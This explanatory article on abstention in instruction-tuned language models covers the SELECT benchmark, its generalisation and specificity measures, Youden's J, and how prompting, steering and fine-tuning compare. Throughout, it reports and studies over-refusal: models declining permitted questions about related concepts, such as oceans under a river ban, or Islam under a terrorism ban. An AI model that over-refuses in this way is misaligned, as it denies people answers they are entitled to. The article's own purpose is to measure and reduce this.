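# Abstaining on unknown concepts and answering related questions in instruction-tuned language models

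## What it means for a language model to abstain

A language model abstains when it declines to answer a question. For example, a chatbot whose operator has told it not to discuss rivers should decline a question about the Nile but still answer questions about oceans. A model with no such instruction, asked about a small village that never appeared in its training text, should say that it does not know the village but still describe the surrounding district if it learned about the district. Either model can abstain too little or too much. The chatbot might describe the Nile because nobody typed the word "river", or it might refuse to discuss the Atlantic. The second model might refuse to describe the district.

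The rivers example comes from *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques* (Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi, 2024), which introduces SELECT, a benchmark built from similarly harmless concepts.

Researchers define abstention differently. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, defines it as refusal to answer a query and treats it as a matter of degree, so a reply that declines and then offers a guess is a partial abstention. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader definition that includes any response that refrains from answering directly. In one of its examples, a dog owner states the prescribed dose of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model that points out the missing weight has abstained in this broader sense, although most people would call that reply helpful.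 For questions about related concepts, the narrow sense is the workable one. In that sense, a model abstains when it declines to answer, whether by saying "I don't know", by refusing or by using a fixed phrase. Anyone comparing figures across benchmarks has to check which sense each benchmark uses, since a heavily hedged answer can count as an abstention in one and as an answer in another.

Over-refusal means declining a question that the model should and could have answered. Researchers use the term for two problems with different causes. In safety research, it means refusing harmless requests that look like malicious ones. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", where the word "kill" triggers the refusal. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the term for a model that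 replies "I don't know" to questions it could have answered correctly.

The opposite failure is hallucination, in which the model presents something false or invented as fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. Some benchmarks count any answer about a concept invented for the test as a hallucination, since there is nothing true to report.

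### Why instruction-tuned models lean towards answering

The first stage of building a chat model is pretraining, in which the model learns to continue text from a very large corpus. The result is a base model. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a base model may respond to a question with more questions, because lists of questions occur in its training data.

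Instruction tuning fixes this with further training on tasks phrased as instructions, each paired with a suitable response. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) rewrote 62 existing datasets as plain-language instructions, using about ten templates for each, and further trained a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) on the mixture. They wanted the model to follow instructions for kinds of task it had not been trained on. Training for later chat models adds a format that separates the user's turns from the model's, and examples of refusing harmful requests.

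Ordinary instruction data pair a question with its answer, whether or not the model ever learned the fact. Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, argue that training only on correct answers teaches a model to guess. Suppose the data contain a question about a village that was absent from pretraining. Training still pushes the model towards the reference answer. One such example teaches the model little about obscure villages, but it reinforces the pattern of giving specific, confident replies to questions about unfamiliar ones. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) supports this account with the finding that a model's invented answers tend to resemble the responses attached to the unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. On this account, changing those responses to "I don't know" should also change how the model responds to unfamiliar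 questions.

Kalai and colleagues identify a second pressure to guess, which comes from grading. Most benchmarks award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns zero, so guessing has the higher average score whenever *p* is above zero. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests therefore train them to guess.

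An instruction-tuned model can still abstain, but abstention usually has to come from something other than the habit of answering questions. The training data can contain refusals. Kirichenko and colleagues tested one family of models after each stage of training and found that some stages strengthened abstention and others weakened it.

### Assigned concepts and unknown concepts

In the opening example, rivers are an assigned concept, which means the model knows about them but has been told or trained not to discuss them. The village is an unknown concept. The model lacks reliable knowledge of it because the village is rare in the training text, too new to appear there, or invented.

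The survey by Wen and colleagues separates the grounds for abstaining using three scores between 0 and 1. For a question *x* and a draft response *y*, *a*(*x*) is how far anyone could answer the question, *c*(*x*, *y*) is the model's confidence in the draft, and *h* is how well the question and the draft fit human values. The system abstains completely if any score is 0 and answers plainly if all are 1. Otherwise, a rule chosen by the designer, such as a weighted average or a cut-off, determines how far it holds back. The unknown village is a case of low *c*. The dog's missing weight is a case of low *a*, because more knowledge about dogs would not help. A ban on questions about rivers fits best under *h*, but imperfectly, because it reflects the operator's policy rather than human values.

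The distinction matters even though the output may be the same short refusal. One reason is that a tester can list in advance which questions fall under a rule. For example, a rule about rivers covers the Nile whichever model is being tested. But knowledge varies between models and changes with further training, so the tester has to estimate what a model knows, usually by asking it questions and checking which ones it gets right.

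Whether a model should also abstain on related concepts depends on whether it has learned about them. A model told to avoid rivers still has all its knowledge of oceans, so declining a question about oceans is a mistake. A model that has learned nothing about one village may have learned nothing about the next village either, in which case it should decline questions about both.

"I don't know" is an honest reply only when the model lacks the knowledge. That is the case for the village, but for the Nile the accurate reply would be that the model may not discuss it. A test that only counts refusals does not distinguish between these cases.

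Much of the best evidence on related concepts concerns assigned concepts, for a good experimental reason. If a model refuses to discuss explosives in a test of an abstention technique, the refusal could come from the technique or from earlier safety training. Vasisht and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by choosing benign concepts, such as rivers, that developers do not train models to refuse to discuss. But findings about rivers a model knows well may not hold for villages it has never encountered, and applying them there requires separate evidence.

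### The tree of concepts

Measuring whether a refusal extends to related questions requires a precise definition of "related". Vasisht and colleagues define it using a tree in which each concept sits below a broader one. They build the tree from YAGO, a public knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them), by following its "is a" links. For example, the Nile is a river, a river is a water body, and so on up to a handful of very broad concepts such as places and people.

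If the target concept in the tree is rivers, its descendants are all the concepts below it, including the Nile, and its ancestors are all those above it, such as water bodies. Its siblings, such as oceans, share its parent. A model that refuses questions about rivers should also refuse questions about the descendants, but it should still answer questions about the siblings and ancestors.

The village shows a limit of the scheme. In a tree of "is a" links, a village sits below the concept of villages, and its siblings are other villages. The district around it is not an ancestor, because a village is not a kind of district. The district sits above the village only if the tree uses "lies in" links instead. Both trees are legitimate, but they give the village different neighbours, so a result on one may not hold on the other. A tree also leaves out connections that matter to a user. Egypt is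 not an ancestor, descendant or sibling of rivers in the "is a" tree, but it is hard to explain Egyptian farming without the Nile.

### Ways to make a model abstain

Zero-shot prompting, in which the operator writes an instruction and gives no examples, is the simplest method. The prompt of Vasisht and colleagues names the concept, tells the model to reply "Abstained" to any query specifically about it, and asks for normal answers to everything else. With unknown concepts, the operator cannot name the target because nobody has a list of what the model does not know, so the prompt has to state a condition instead. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to answer "I don't know" if it is uncertain or does not know. *Dr. No* (2026), a paper on steering, describes abstention prompts of this general kind as a coarse global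 control, since one instruction applies to every question.

Few-shot prompting adds worked examples, and Vasisht and colleagues supply six. Three show a refusal, one to a question about the target concept and two to questions about its descendants. The other three show ordinary answers to questions about siblings and parents. Each example also includes reasoning about whether the question relates to the forbidden concept, and the model must write out similar reasoning before it answers (chain-of-thought prompting).

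Activation steering leaves the prompt unchanged and alters the activations, the numbers that pass through the network while it processes a question. Vasisht and colleagues use a conditional version. To get a concept vector, they run the model on pairs of questions, one about rivers and one not, record the difference in activations at each layer, and keep the main direction of those differences (the first principal component). For each new question, they measure how closely its activations align with that direction at up to three selected layers. If the match exceeds a threshold, the method treats the question as being about rivers and adds a refusal vector, derived similarly from harmful and harmless requests, to push the output towards declining. The method requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot apply it to a model they reach only through a company's interface.

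Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes the model's parameters by training on questions paired with the desired responses. For an assigned concept, the desired response is a refusal. Vasisht and colleagues took 20 questions about the target concept and 20 about its descendants, generated eight refusals for each question, and mixed in about five ordinary answers for every refusal so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. For an unknown concept, the trainer first has to find out what the model does not know. In refusal-aware instruction tuning, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the trainer asks the model the training questions, keeps the answers to those the model gets right, and replaces the other answers with "I don't know".

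Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses to the same question, one marked as better than the other, and makes the better response more likely relative to the worse one. It usually follows a round of SFT. *Parametric Knowledge is Not All You Need* (2026) marks a correct answer as better than "I don't know" when the question is answerable, and "I don't know" as better than a wrong answer when it is not. While SFT only shows the model what to do, DPO also shows it what to avoid, which can include needless refusals as well as bad guesses.

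In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a reward function scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. What the model learns about abstaining therefore depends on the reward. Wen and colleagues describe work in which the reward ranks abstaining above a wrong answer. For example, if a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, then an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, on average. That is positive only if *p* is above one half, so the model does better to abstain when *p* is below one half. Without the penalty for wrong answers, the model again has an incentive to guess, as in an exam.

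A confidence threshold makes a system abstain without changing the model's parameters. A separate program estimates how likely an answer is to be correct, for instance from the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, or from how well several answers to the same question agree. If the estimate falls below a set value, the program returns a refusal instead of the answer. The operator can make the system more or less cautious by changing that value. The method is useful for unknown concepts to the extent that the confidence estimates are accurate. It is close to useless for assigned concepts, because a model told to avoid rivers may still be confident, and correct, about the Nile.

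## Two measures: generalisation and specificity

Vasisht and colleagues presented SELECT at NAACL 2025, a computational linguistics conference. They use two measures of how well a model's refusals follow the concept tree. If a model should refuse questions about rivers, generalisation measures whether it also refuses questions about the Nile, and specificity measures whether it still answers questions about oceans.

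### The concepts and questions in SELECT

Vasisht and colleagues took their concepts from YAGO 4.5. They started with five broad concepts (products, people, places, organisations and creative works) and followed the "is a" links down until a branch ended or reached a depth of six. If a branch ended in a class with individual members, such as rivers, they added up to five members at random. They dropped branches with fewer than three steps from top to bottom because these would have given little opportunity to test whether refusals spread through the tree. Of the resulting 394 concepts, 290 have no descendants and therefore no generalisation score, so that measure uses only the other 104.

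The dataset also includes 156 compositions, made by putting pairs of concepts into 12 hand-written templates, such as "dumping plastics in rivers" and "consuming whisky in parks". Compositions have their own tree, with "novels about people" below "books about people". They make the task harder because the model has to account for both concepts. A ban on water bodies in England should cover rivers in London, but not England in general or rivers in Egypt. Many real policies probably combine concepts in this way rather than ban a single concept such as rivers.

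OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the questions. It produced 50 for each of the 394 concepts, of which Vasisht and colleagues kept 20 for training and prompt examples and 30 for testing, giving 11,820 test questions. It also produced 30 for each composition, of which 20 were used for testing, adding another 3,120. Its instructions included five real user queries as style examples. For an ambiguous name such as Washington, they also listed the concept's ancestors to show whether the state or the person was meant. One question about rivers was about the leading causes of river pollution worldwide. Vasisht and colleagues read 180 questions about 18 concepts and found them plausible and relevant. They concede that real users may ask different things, and that GPT-4o, one of the six models tested, may have an advantage or handicap on questions it wrote.

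### What the scores count

Let *c* be the target concept. *D*(*c*) is the set of its descendants, *S*(*c*) its siblings and *A*(*c*) its ancestors. After someone has applied an abstention technique to the model for *c*, Vasisht and colleagues compute three figures:

- Abstention rate = questions about *c* that the model declines ÷ all questions about *c*
- Generalisation = questions about *D*(*c*) that the model declines ÷ all questions about *D*(*c*)
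- Specificity = questions about *S*(*c*) and *A*(*c*) that the model does not decline ÷ all questions about *S*(*c*) and *A*(*c*)

They then average each figure over the concepts in the tree. The other two figures do not include the abstention rate, so a model can refuse every question about rivers in general and still score zero on generalisation.

Specificity counts any reply that is not a refusal, whether or not it is correct. A reply containing three invented facts about the Atlantic gets the same credit as an accurate description. This matters little for oceans, which every model in the test has learned about, but it would matter a lot for concepts that a model has only partly learned.

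A program identifies refusals by looking for phrases such as "I cannot" or "must abstain". Some responses open with a refusal and then answer anyway, so the program counts a response as an answer if "however" or "but" follows the refusal, more than 100 words remain, and the next word is something like "can" or "here" and not "not". Vasisht and colleagues labelled 934 responses by hand, half of them refusals, and the program matched 93.8% of the labels. It misclassified 8.8% of the answers as refusals, compared with 13.1% for phrase matching alone. GPT-4o with worked examples reached 93.5% accuracy on the same sample, about the same as the simpler program.

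An answer misread as a refusal raises generalisation and lowers specificity. The 8.8% misreading rate cannot hold for every model and technique, because it would limit specificity to about 91%, and some published values are close to 98%.

### A worked example

Suppose the target is rivers and the tree contains two descendants, two siblings and one parent, with 30 questions about each. All the numbers are made up.

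| Concept | Relation to rivers | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nile | Descendant | 21 | 9 |
| Thames | Descendant | 18 | 12 |
| Oceans | Sibling | 3 | 27 |
| Lakes | Sibling | 9 | 21 |
| Water bodies | Parent | 12 | 18 |

The model refuses 39 of the 60 questions about the Nile and the Thames, so generalisation is 65%. It answers 66 of the 90 questions about oceans, lakes and water bodies, so specificity is 73.3%.

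The specificity figure of 73.3% combines two different results. The model answers 48 of the 60 questions about siblings (80%), but only 18 of the 30 about the parent concept, water bodies (60%). An operator who saw only the combined figure would not know that the model refuses two in five questions about water bodies.

The mix of siblings and ancestors also depends on the shape of the tree. If a model scores 80% on every sibling and 60% on every ancestor, its specificity is 78% for a target with nine siblings and one ancestor, but 65% for a target with one sibling and three ancestors. In SELECT a concept has 3.2 ancestors on average, enough to affect the pooled figure substantially, so separate figures for siblings and ancestors would be more informative.

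A score for a single concept also calls for caution because the sample is small. With 60 questions, a 65% score has a standard error of about six percentage points, even if we generously assume that the questions are independent. Vasisht and colleagues reduce this noise by averaging over many concepts and five runs.

### Refusing at random, and Youden's J

A model that refuses everything scores 100% on generalisation and 0% on specificity. A model that refuses nothing scores 0% and 100%. Between them lies a whole family of equally useless models. Suppose a model ignores the question and refuses with probability *q*. On average its generalisation is *q* and its specificity is 1 − *q*, so the two add up to 100% whatever the value of *q*. (In a finite test the sum will land near 100%, by luck a little above or below.)

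This means that neither score is informative alone, but the amount by which their sum exceeds 100% is. Medical statisticians have used that amount since 1950, when W. J. Youden proposed it for diagnostic tests. In medicine, as *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* defines the terms, sensitivity is the probability that a diseased person tests positive, and specificity is the probability that a healthy person tests negative. *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values* derives the index by subtracting both error rates from one:

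*J* = 1 − (false-positive rate + false-negative rate) = sensitivity + specificity − 1

To apply this to abstention, treat a question about a descendant as a diseased patient and a refusal as a positive test. Write *r*<sub>D</sub> for the model's refusal rate on descendants and *r*<sub>N</sub> for its refusal rate on siblings and ancestors. Generalisation is *r*<sub>D</sub> and specificity is 1 − *r*<sub>N</sub>, so

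*J* = *r*<sub>D</sub> + (1 − *r*<sub>N</sub>) − 1 = *r*<sub>D</sub> − *r*<sub>N</sub>

*J* is therefore the difference between two refusal rates. In the example, the model refuses 65% of the questions about particular rivers and 26.7% of those about the relatives, so *J* is 38.3 points. A perfect model scores 100. A negative value means the model refuses questions about oceans more often than questions about the Nile. *From blue November to broader diagnosis* (Silveira, Rocha and colleagues, 2025) gives the medical version as a rule of thumb that a diagnostic test is useful only if its sensitivity and specificity add up to more than one.

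*PhantomBench* (2026), a benchmark of invented concepts, makes the same comparison in a graph that plots each model's abstention rate on invented concepts against its rate on common real ones. A model's height above the diagonal is its *J*, so a model that abstains equally often on both has a *J* of zero. The three models with the highest abstention rates on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so part of their apparent skill may have been a general tendency to abstain.

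Vasisht and colleagues compare techniques partly by the gap between generalisation and specificity, and they treat a small gap as a sign of a good trade-off. However, a model can have a small gap and still perform poorly on both measures. A model that refuses at random half the time scores 50% on each, so its gap is zero, the best possible, but its *J* is also zero. A model that scores 95% and 75% does better on both measures and has a *J* of 70, yet its gap is 20 points. If the gap is reported with its sign, it does show whether a model leans towards refusing or answering.

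*J* has the opposite weakness, because it doesn't show which of the two scores is higher. *Binary diagnostic tests* points out that a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 has the same index, 0.6, as a test with those values swapped. An operator with a legal reason for the ban would much prefer 90% generalisation and 70% specificity to the reverse, but a geography teacher might not. Anyone who reports *J* should also report both scores.

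The equal weights in *J* also imply a judgement about how bad each kind of error is. *New patient-oriented summary measure of net total gain in certainty* notes that the index is a fair summary when the two kinds of error are about equally bad. How often each kind of question comes up matters too. Suppose that one question in ten is about a particular river and the other nine are about related concepts. Losing a point of specificity then causes nine times as many errors as losing a point of generalisation, yet *J* falls by the same amount. Ranking models by *J* in that setting therefore means treating each forbidden answer as nine times as bad as each needless refusal. That weighting may be right, but the operator should choose it deliberately.

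Accuracy and the F-measure are more familiar summaries than *J*, but they have a worse problem. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, calls the quantity that *J* measures informedness, and argues that both summaries can make a less informed system look better than a more informed one. The F-measure is the harmonic mean of recall (here, generalisation) and precision (here, the share of refusals that were right). A model that refuses all 150 questions in the example has a recall of 100% and a precision of 40%, which gives an F-measure of 57%. A model that refuses 20 of the 60 questions about the Nile and the Thames and none of the other 90 has an F-measure of only 50%, although its *J* is 33 points and the first model's is zero.

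### Where the tree and the ban part ways

These measures assume that a model that refuses questions about a concept should also refuse questions about anything below it in the tree, and no others. This is clearly right for the Nile, but harder to judge for some other questions.

SELECT labels each question by the concept GPT-4o wrote it for, even if the answer falls under another concept. For example, "Which body of water runs through London?" could be labelled as a question about water bodies, though the answer is a river. If a model told to abstain on rivers refused this question, the refusal would count against specificity, but an operator who wants no talk of rivers may well want it. The zero-shot prompt doesn't resolve such cases, because it tells the model to refuse queries "specifically about" rivers and to answer normally only those "unrelated" to rivers. Many questions about water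 bodies are neither, so refusing them is arguably consistent with the instructions. Some of the measured over-refusal on ancestors may therefore come from the prompt's wording. The hand check of 180 questions doesn't show how common such cases are, because it covered only whether each question suited its own concept, not whether the answer fell under another.

The reverse problem arises when someone asks which capital city lies on the Nile. The question is about Cairo and mentions the river only as a landmark, so most operators would presumably want the model to answer. But if GPT-4o had written the question for the Nile, a refusal would raise the generalisation score. If it had written the question for Cairo, the reply would affect neither score, since Cairo is not a relative of rivers in the "is a" tree. Someone still has to decide which concept a question is about, because the tree shows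 only how concepts are related.

Some concepts also belong to more than one broader class. Suchanek, Alam and colleagues (2023), in *YAGO 4.5*, report an average of 2.6 paths from an individual thing up to the root, so YAGO's hierarchy is a graph and not a strict tree. They forbid most overlaps between the broadest classes, so nothing can be both a person and a place, but they allow something to be both a place and an organisation, or both a product and a creative work. Those last four classes are all among SELECT's starting points. A university, for example, could be classed as both a place and an organisation. If an operator bans organisations, it is unclear whether the model should still describe the university's campus. The model would refuse if it followed every link from the university to a broader class, but would answer if it followed only the link to places.

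When a composition could have more than one parent, Vasisht and colleagues keep only one, preferring the choice that makes the tree deeper. For example, "novels about sportspeople" could go under "novels about people" or "books about sportspeople". If it goes under "novels about people", it is not a descendant, sibling or ancestor of "books about sportspeople". Questions about it are then left out of both scores for a ban on books about sportspeople, even though the ban should cover a novel about a footballer, which is a book about a sportsperson.

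In the most troubling case, which Vasisht and colleagues raise themselves, a model told not to discuss terrorism might also refuse questions about Islam because of stereotypes learned from its training text. They describe this as hypothetical but plausible, and they did not test it. The benchmark's measures would probably miss it. Islam is not a kind of terrorism, terrorism is not a kind of religion, and the two share no close parent in the benchmark's tree, so questions about Islam would not enter either score. Specificity covers only refusals that spread to related concepts in the tree, so testing for refusals that spread through associations in the training text requires a separate list of questions, written by someone who has considered who might be harmed.

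### The same words in other fields

SELECT's two measures correspond only roughly to sensitivity and specificity in medicine. Generalisation is like sensitivity, but it leaves out questions about the target itself, which the abstention rate covers. Medical specificity concerns everyone without the disease, whereas SELECT's specificity concerns only concepts closely related to the target, which makes it a harder test than one with random harmless questions.

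Research on knowledge editing, which changes a single fact stored in a model without retraining the whole model, shows how much the choice of comparison matters. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) tested several methods on GPT-2 XL, an older open model. Ordinary fine-tuning seemed almost harmless when they measured specificity with facts from a large unrelated pool, where accuracy fell only from 24.2% to 23.2%. But on neighbouring subjects, for which the old answer was true and should have stayed true, the share of cases in which the model preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. By the same reasoning, questions about film stars are a weak test of the specificity of a river ban, and SELECT's use of siblings is a sound choice.

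Generalisation means something different in model editing than in SELECT. In one edit, Meng and colleagues changed a model to say, falsely, that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine. The edit generalises if the model also gives the new answer when the question is reworded. It is specific if the model does not start to place Robert Millikan, another physicist, in medicine, as it did after two of the editing methods. A paraphrase asks the same thing about the same subject, so the closest measure in SELECT is the abstention rate. An editing method with 96% generalisation may never have been tested on anything like the step from rivers to the Nile. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) still uses paraphrases to measure generalisation and unrelated facts to measure specificity.

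The summary score used in editing also doesn't carry over well. Meng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of the success rates on the edited fact, its paraphrases and its neighbours. If we took the harmonic mean of generalisation and specificity, a model that refuses everything would score zero, which is sensible, but the coin toss would score 50%. A model with 100% generalisation and 30% specificity would score only 46%, despite a *J* of 30 points.

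*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) makes the neighbour test for editing harder by placing the edited statement before each question about a neighbour. Abstention tests could usefully borrow this idea by mentioning rivers and then asking about oceans, which is close to the problem of the capital on the Nile.

In machine learning, generalisation usually means performance on data not used in training. SELECT's 30 test questions per concept are separate from the 20 for training, so even the abstention rate on rivers measures generalisation in this broad sense. The narrower generalisation score can mix the two senses because the techniques use different numbers of questions about descendants as examples. Supervised fine-tuning uses 20, activation steering uses five, and zero-shot prompting uses none, so the same score can reflect quite different amounts of help. A fine-tuned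 model that refuses a new question about the Nile may be repeating a pattern from its examples, while a model with only the zero-shot instruction has to infer that a ban on rivers includes the Nile.

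## How prompting, steering and fine-tuning score on the two measures

Vasisht and colleagues used SELECT to compare five ways of making a model abstain: zero-shot prompting, few-shot prompting with written reasoning, conditional activation steering, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and SFT followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). Most of these get a model to refuse questions about rivers. They are less effective at getting it to refuse questions about the Nile and to keep answering questions about oceans, and a technique that does one of these well usually does the other badly.

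### Six models and five techniques

Four of the six models have openly available parameters: Gemma 2 in two sizes (2 billion and 9 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Vasisht and colleagues had no access to the internals of the other two, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, so they tested only the prompts on them. All six models date from 2023 or 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. Nobody appears to have published a rerun of SELECT on newer models, so the evidence on them comes from related tests. Those tests can support or weaken SELECT's findings, but their designs differ too much to update its numbers.

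Each trial banned one concept. To ban rivers, for example, Vasisht and colleagues applied a technique, asked the model the test questions about rivers and related concepts in the tree, and counted the refusals. They started afresh for each concept, so fine-tuning required training a separate version of the model every time. They repeated each combination of model and technique five times and averaged the results.

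The techniques used very different amounts of material. Zero-shot prompting used only the instruction, few-shot prompting added six worked examples, and steering used 40 questions per concept. For rivers, 15 would be about rivers, five about particular rivers, 15 about concepts elsewhere in the tree, and five about the parent and sibling concepts. Vasisht and colleagues held back five related and five unrelated questions to choose the layers and the threshold. They paired each remaining related question with each remaining unrelated one and used the resulting 225 pairs to find the direction that marks the concept.

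They then adjusted the refusal vector until the model refused more than 90% of 40 harmless test questions. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (2024) explains that ordinary steering, which leaves the vector on all the time, makes models refuse all instructions, and that the added condition restores selectivity. It also warns that the results depend heavily on settings such as the threshold. A steered model can therefore still describe the Nile, either because the question's activations don't match the rivers direction closely enough or because they match but the push towards refusal is too weak.

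SFT used the most data, with 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers. The ordinary answers were to questions from anywhere outside the target's branch of the tree, without emphasising close relatives such as oceans. Vasisht and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small add-on with about 1% as many parameters as the model, on ten passes through these 1,920 examples. For DPO, they continued from that point with 960 pairs of responses, two favouring an ordinary answer for each one favouring a refusal.

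### Refusing rivers without refusing the Nile

The abstention rate on the target exceeds 80% in 16 of the 24 combinations of model and technique. The exceptions include DPO on all four models and zero-shot prompting on Gemma 2 2B and GPT-3.5 Turbo. When prompted zero-shot, these two models mostly did not follow the instruction, refusing 25% and 37% of the questions about the target, respectively.

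The table gives three percentages for each of four models, in the order abstention on the target, generalisation and specificity.

| Technique | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 25.2 / 6.0 / 97.9 | 97.4 / 72.6 / 78.5 | 97.4 / 87.6 / 49.2 | 97.9 / 69.2 / 95.3 |
| Few-shot prompting | 99.4 / 97.6 / 23.3 | 97.0 / 83.8 / 68.6 | 76.1 / 41.3 / 94.9 | 99.7 / 79.6 / 94.6 |
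| Steering | 81.6 / 53.2 / 90.8 | 97.6 / 69.0 / 79.2 | 89.7 / 57.4 / 91.3 | not tested |
| SFT | 86.4 / 78.3 / 70.7 | 82.2 / 76.3 / 69.6 | 87.9 / 78.2 / 77.7 | not tested |
| SFT plus DPO | 74.0 / 53.1 / 84.7 | 70.2 / 67.4 / 75.5 | 58.7 / 33.5 / 90.3 | not tested |

Generalisation is lower than the abstention rate in every cell. Across models, the gap averages 21 to 26 points for prompting and steering, but only 7 for SFT. Under the zero-shot prompt, GPT-4o refuses nearly every question about the target but answers three in ten questions about its descendants.

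Part of the drop may come from the averaging, because only the broader concepts have descendants and so count towards the generalisation average. Models refuse slightly less often when the target is broad, so the two averages would differ a little even if every model treated descendants like the target. This effect is probably a few points at most, which is small compared with a drop of 26 points but could account for much of SFT's 7-point drop.

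A high abstention rate can also be misleading. With few-shot prompting, Gemma 2 2B refuses 99.4% of questions about the target, the best result for that model, but it also refuses about three in four questions about siblings and ancestors. An operator who tested only refusals about the target would choose this prompt and get a chatbot that also refuses most questions about related concepts, such as oceans.

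### Does fine-tuning have the best trade-off?

Vasisht and colleagues conclude that SFT offers the best trade-off between generalisation and specificity. They cite its small drop on descendants and the gap between its two scores, which averages 10 points, compared with 26 to 47 for prompting and steering. But even a model that refuses at random can have a gap of zero, so Youden's *J* is a better test of the claim.

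Vasisht and colleagues do not report *J*. The next table gives values calculated from their average scores across the four open models, the only models on which they tried every technique.

| Technique | Generalisation (%) | Specificity (%) | *J* (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 54.1 | 79.3 | 33.4 |
| Few-shot prompting | 71.9 | 67.0 | 38.9 |
| Steering | 60.7 | 86.4 | 47.1 |
| SFT | 79.4 | 69.2 | 48.6 |
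| SFT plus DPO | 46.1 | 85.1 | 31.2 |

SFT ranks first, but its 1.5-point lead over steering is too small to matter. SFT has the higher *J* on Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, and steering has the higher *J* on the other two models. The generalisation and specificity scores were also published without margins of error, and the margins on the simpler abstention rates are up to ±3.5 points.

Steering and SFT differ mainly in how they err, with steering leaving the model too willing to discuss the Nile and SFT leaving it too reluctant to discuss oceans. In Vasisht and colleagues' results, a steered model answers 86% of the questions about siblings and ancestors, while a fine-tuned one answers 69%. They take the large gaps for prompting and steering as a sign that those techniques over-refuse, but these scores suggest the opposite for steering.

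Mistral 7B's results show that the gap is a poor measure of how well a model tells the concepts apart. With the zero-shot prompt it scores 87.6% on generalisation and 49.2% on specificity, which means it refuses far too much. With the few-shot prompt it scores 41.3% and 94.9%, which means it answers far too much. Yet *J* is almost the same for both prompts, at 36.8 and 36.2 points. The few-shot examples made Mistral answer more questions about all the concepts near the target, but hardly changed how well it separated descendants from the rest.

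Few-shot prompting improves that separation on some models. *J* rises from 16 to 58 points on GPT-3.5 Turbo, mostly because the model starts to obey the ban, and from 65 to 74 on GPT-4o, the highest value in the study. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two prompts reach 51 and 52 points, above steering (48) and SFT (46). A ranking of techniques based on the four-model averages would therefore be wrong for Llama, and an operator would do better to test methods on the model they plan to use.

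SFT's training data also included many more questions about descendants than the other techniques' data did, and generalisation measures performance on such questions. SFT's narrow lead in *J* might disappear if every technique used the same examples.

Adding DPO after SFT made the results worse in this study. It raised specificity by 16 points over SFT alone but lowered generalisation by 33, and Gemma 2 9B refused only 49% of questions about the target itself. Twice as many preference pairs favoured answering as refusing, which may have undone some of the refusals learned during SFT. Vasisht and colleagues suggest that SFT alone works better when the data are good but limited. They tried only one main recipe, so this is weak evidence against DPO in general.

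### Training on the nearest harmless questions

SFT's over-refusal may come more from its training data than from fine-tuning itself. The ordinary examples in that data could come from anywhere outside the target's branch, so few of them would have taught the model to keep answering questions about oceans.

In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the ordinary examples are close in topic to the forbidden requests. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from 2025, to refuse requests for political manipulation but still answer other questions about politics. When they trained it mainly on refusals, it also learned to refuse safe requests. In one run, its refusal rate rose from 9% to 85% on the forbidden requests and from 2% to 74% on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming wording.

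They then generated pairs of prompts on the same subject, one asking for manipulation and the other for something harmless, and added about 5,000 of the harmless prompts to the training data. On new pairs, refusals of the harmless prompts fell from 32.9% to 4.2%, while refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 91.9% to 87.7%. The difference between the two refusal rates, *J*, rose from about 59 points to about 84.

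That is a far larger improvement than any switch between SFT and steering in SELECT. But the new pairs came from the same kind of generator as the training pairs, and López-Ávila and colleagues had not finished checking the two sets for near-duplicates. They also trained on the harmless examples differently from the refusals, using a term that kept the model's output close to the original model's, so proximity may not explain all of the improvement. The paper covers only one topic, and most of its experiments use one model. Still, a developer who fine-tunes a model to avoid rivers has good reason to include many questions about oceans and lakes in the training data.

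### Newer models with a job description

The best recent evidence on prompting comes from *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025), which tested a different kind of rule. It gave each model 21 roles, such as a bank assistant or a medical appointment scheduler. The prompt for each role listed what the model could discuss, told it to refuse everything else, and supplied a standard refusal and some examples. The models were supposed to refuse 3,351 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and answer 50 questions per role that fitted the job.

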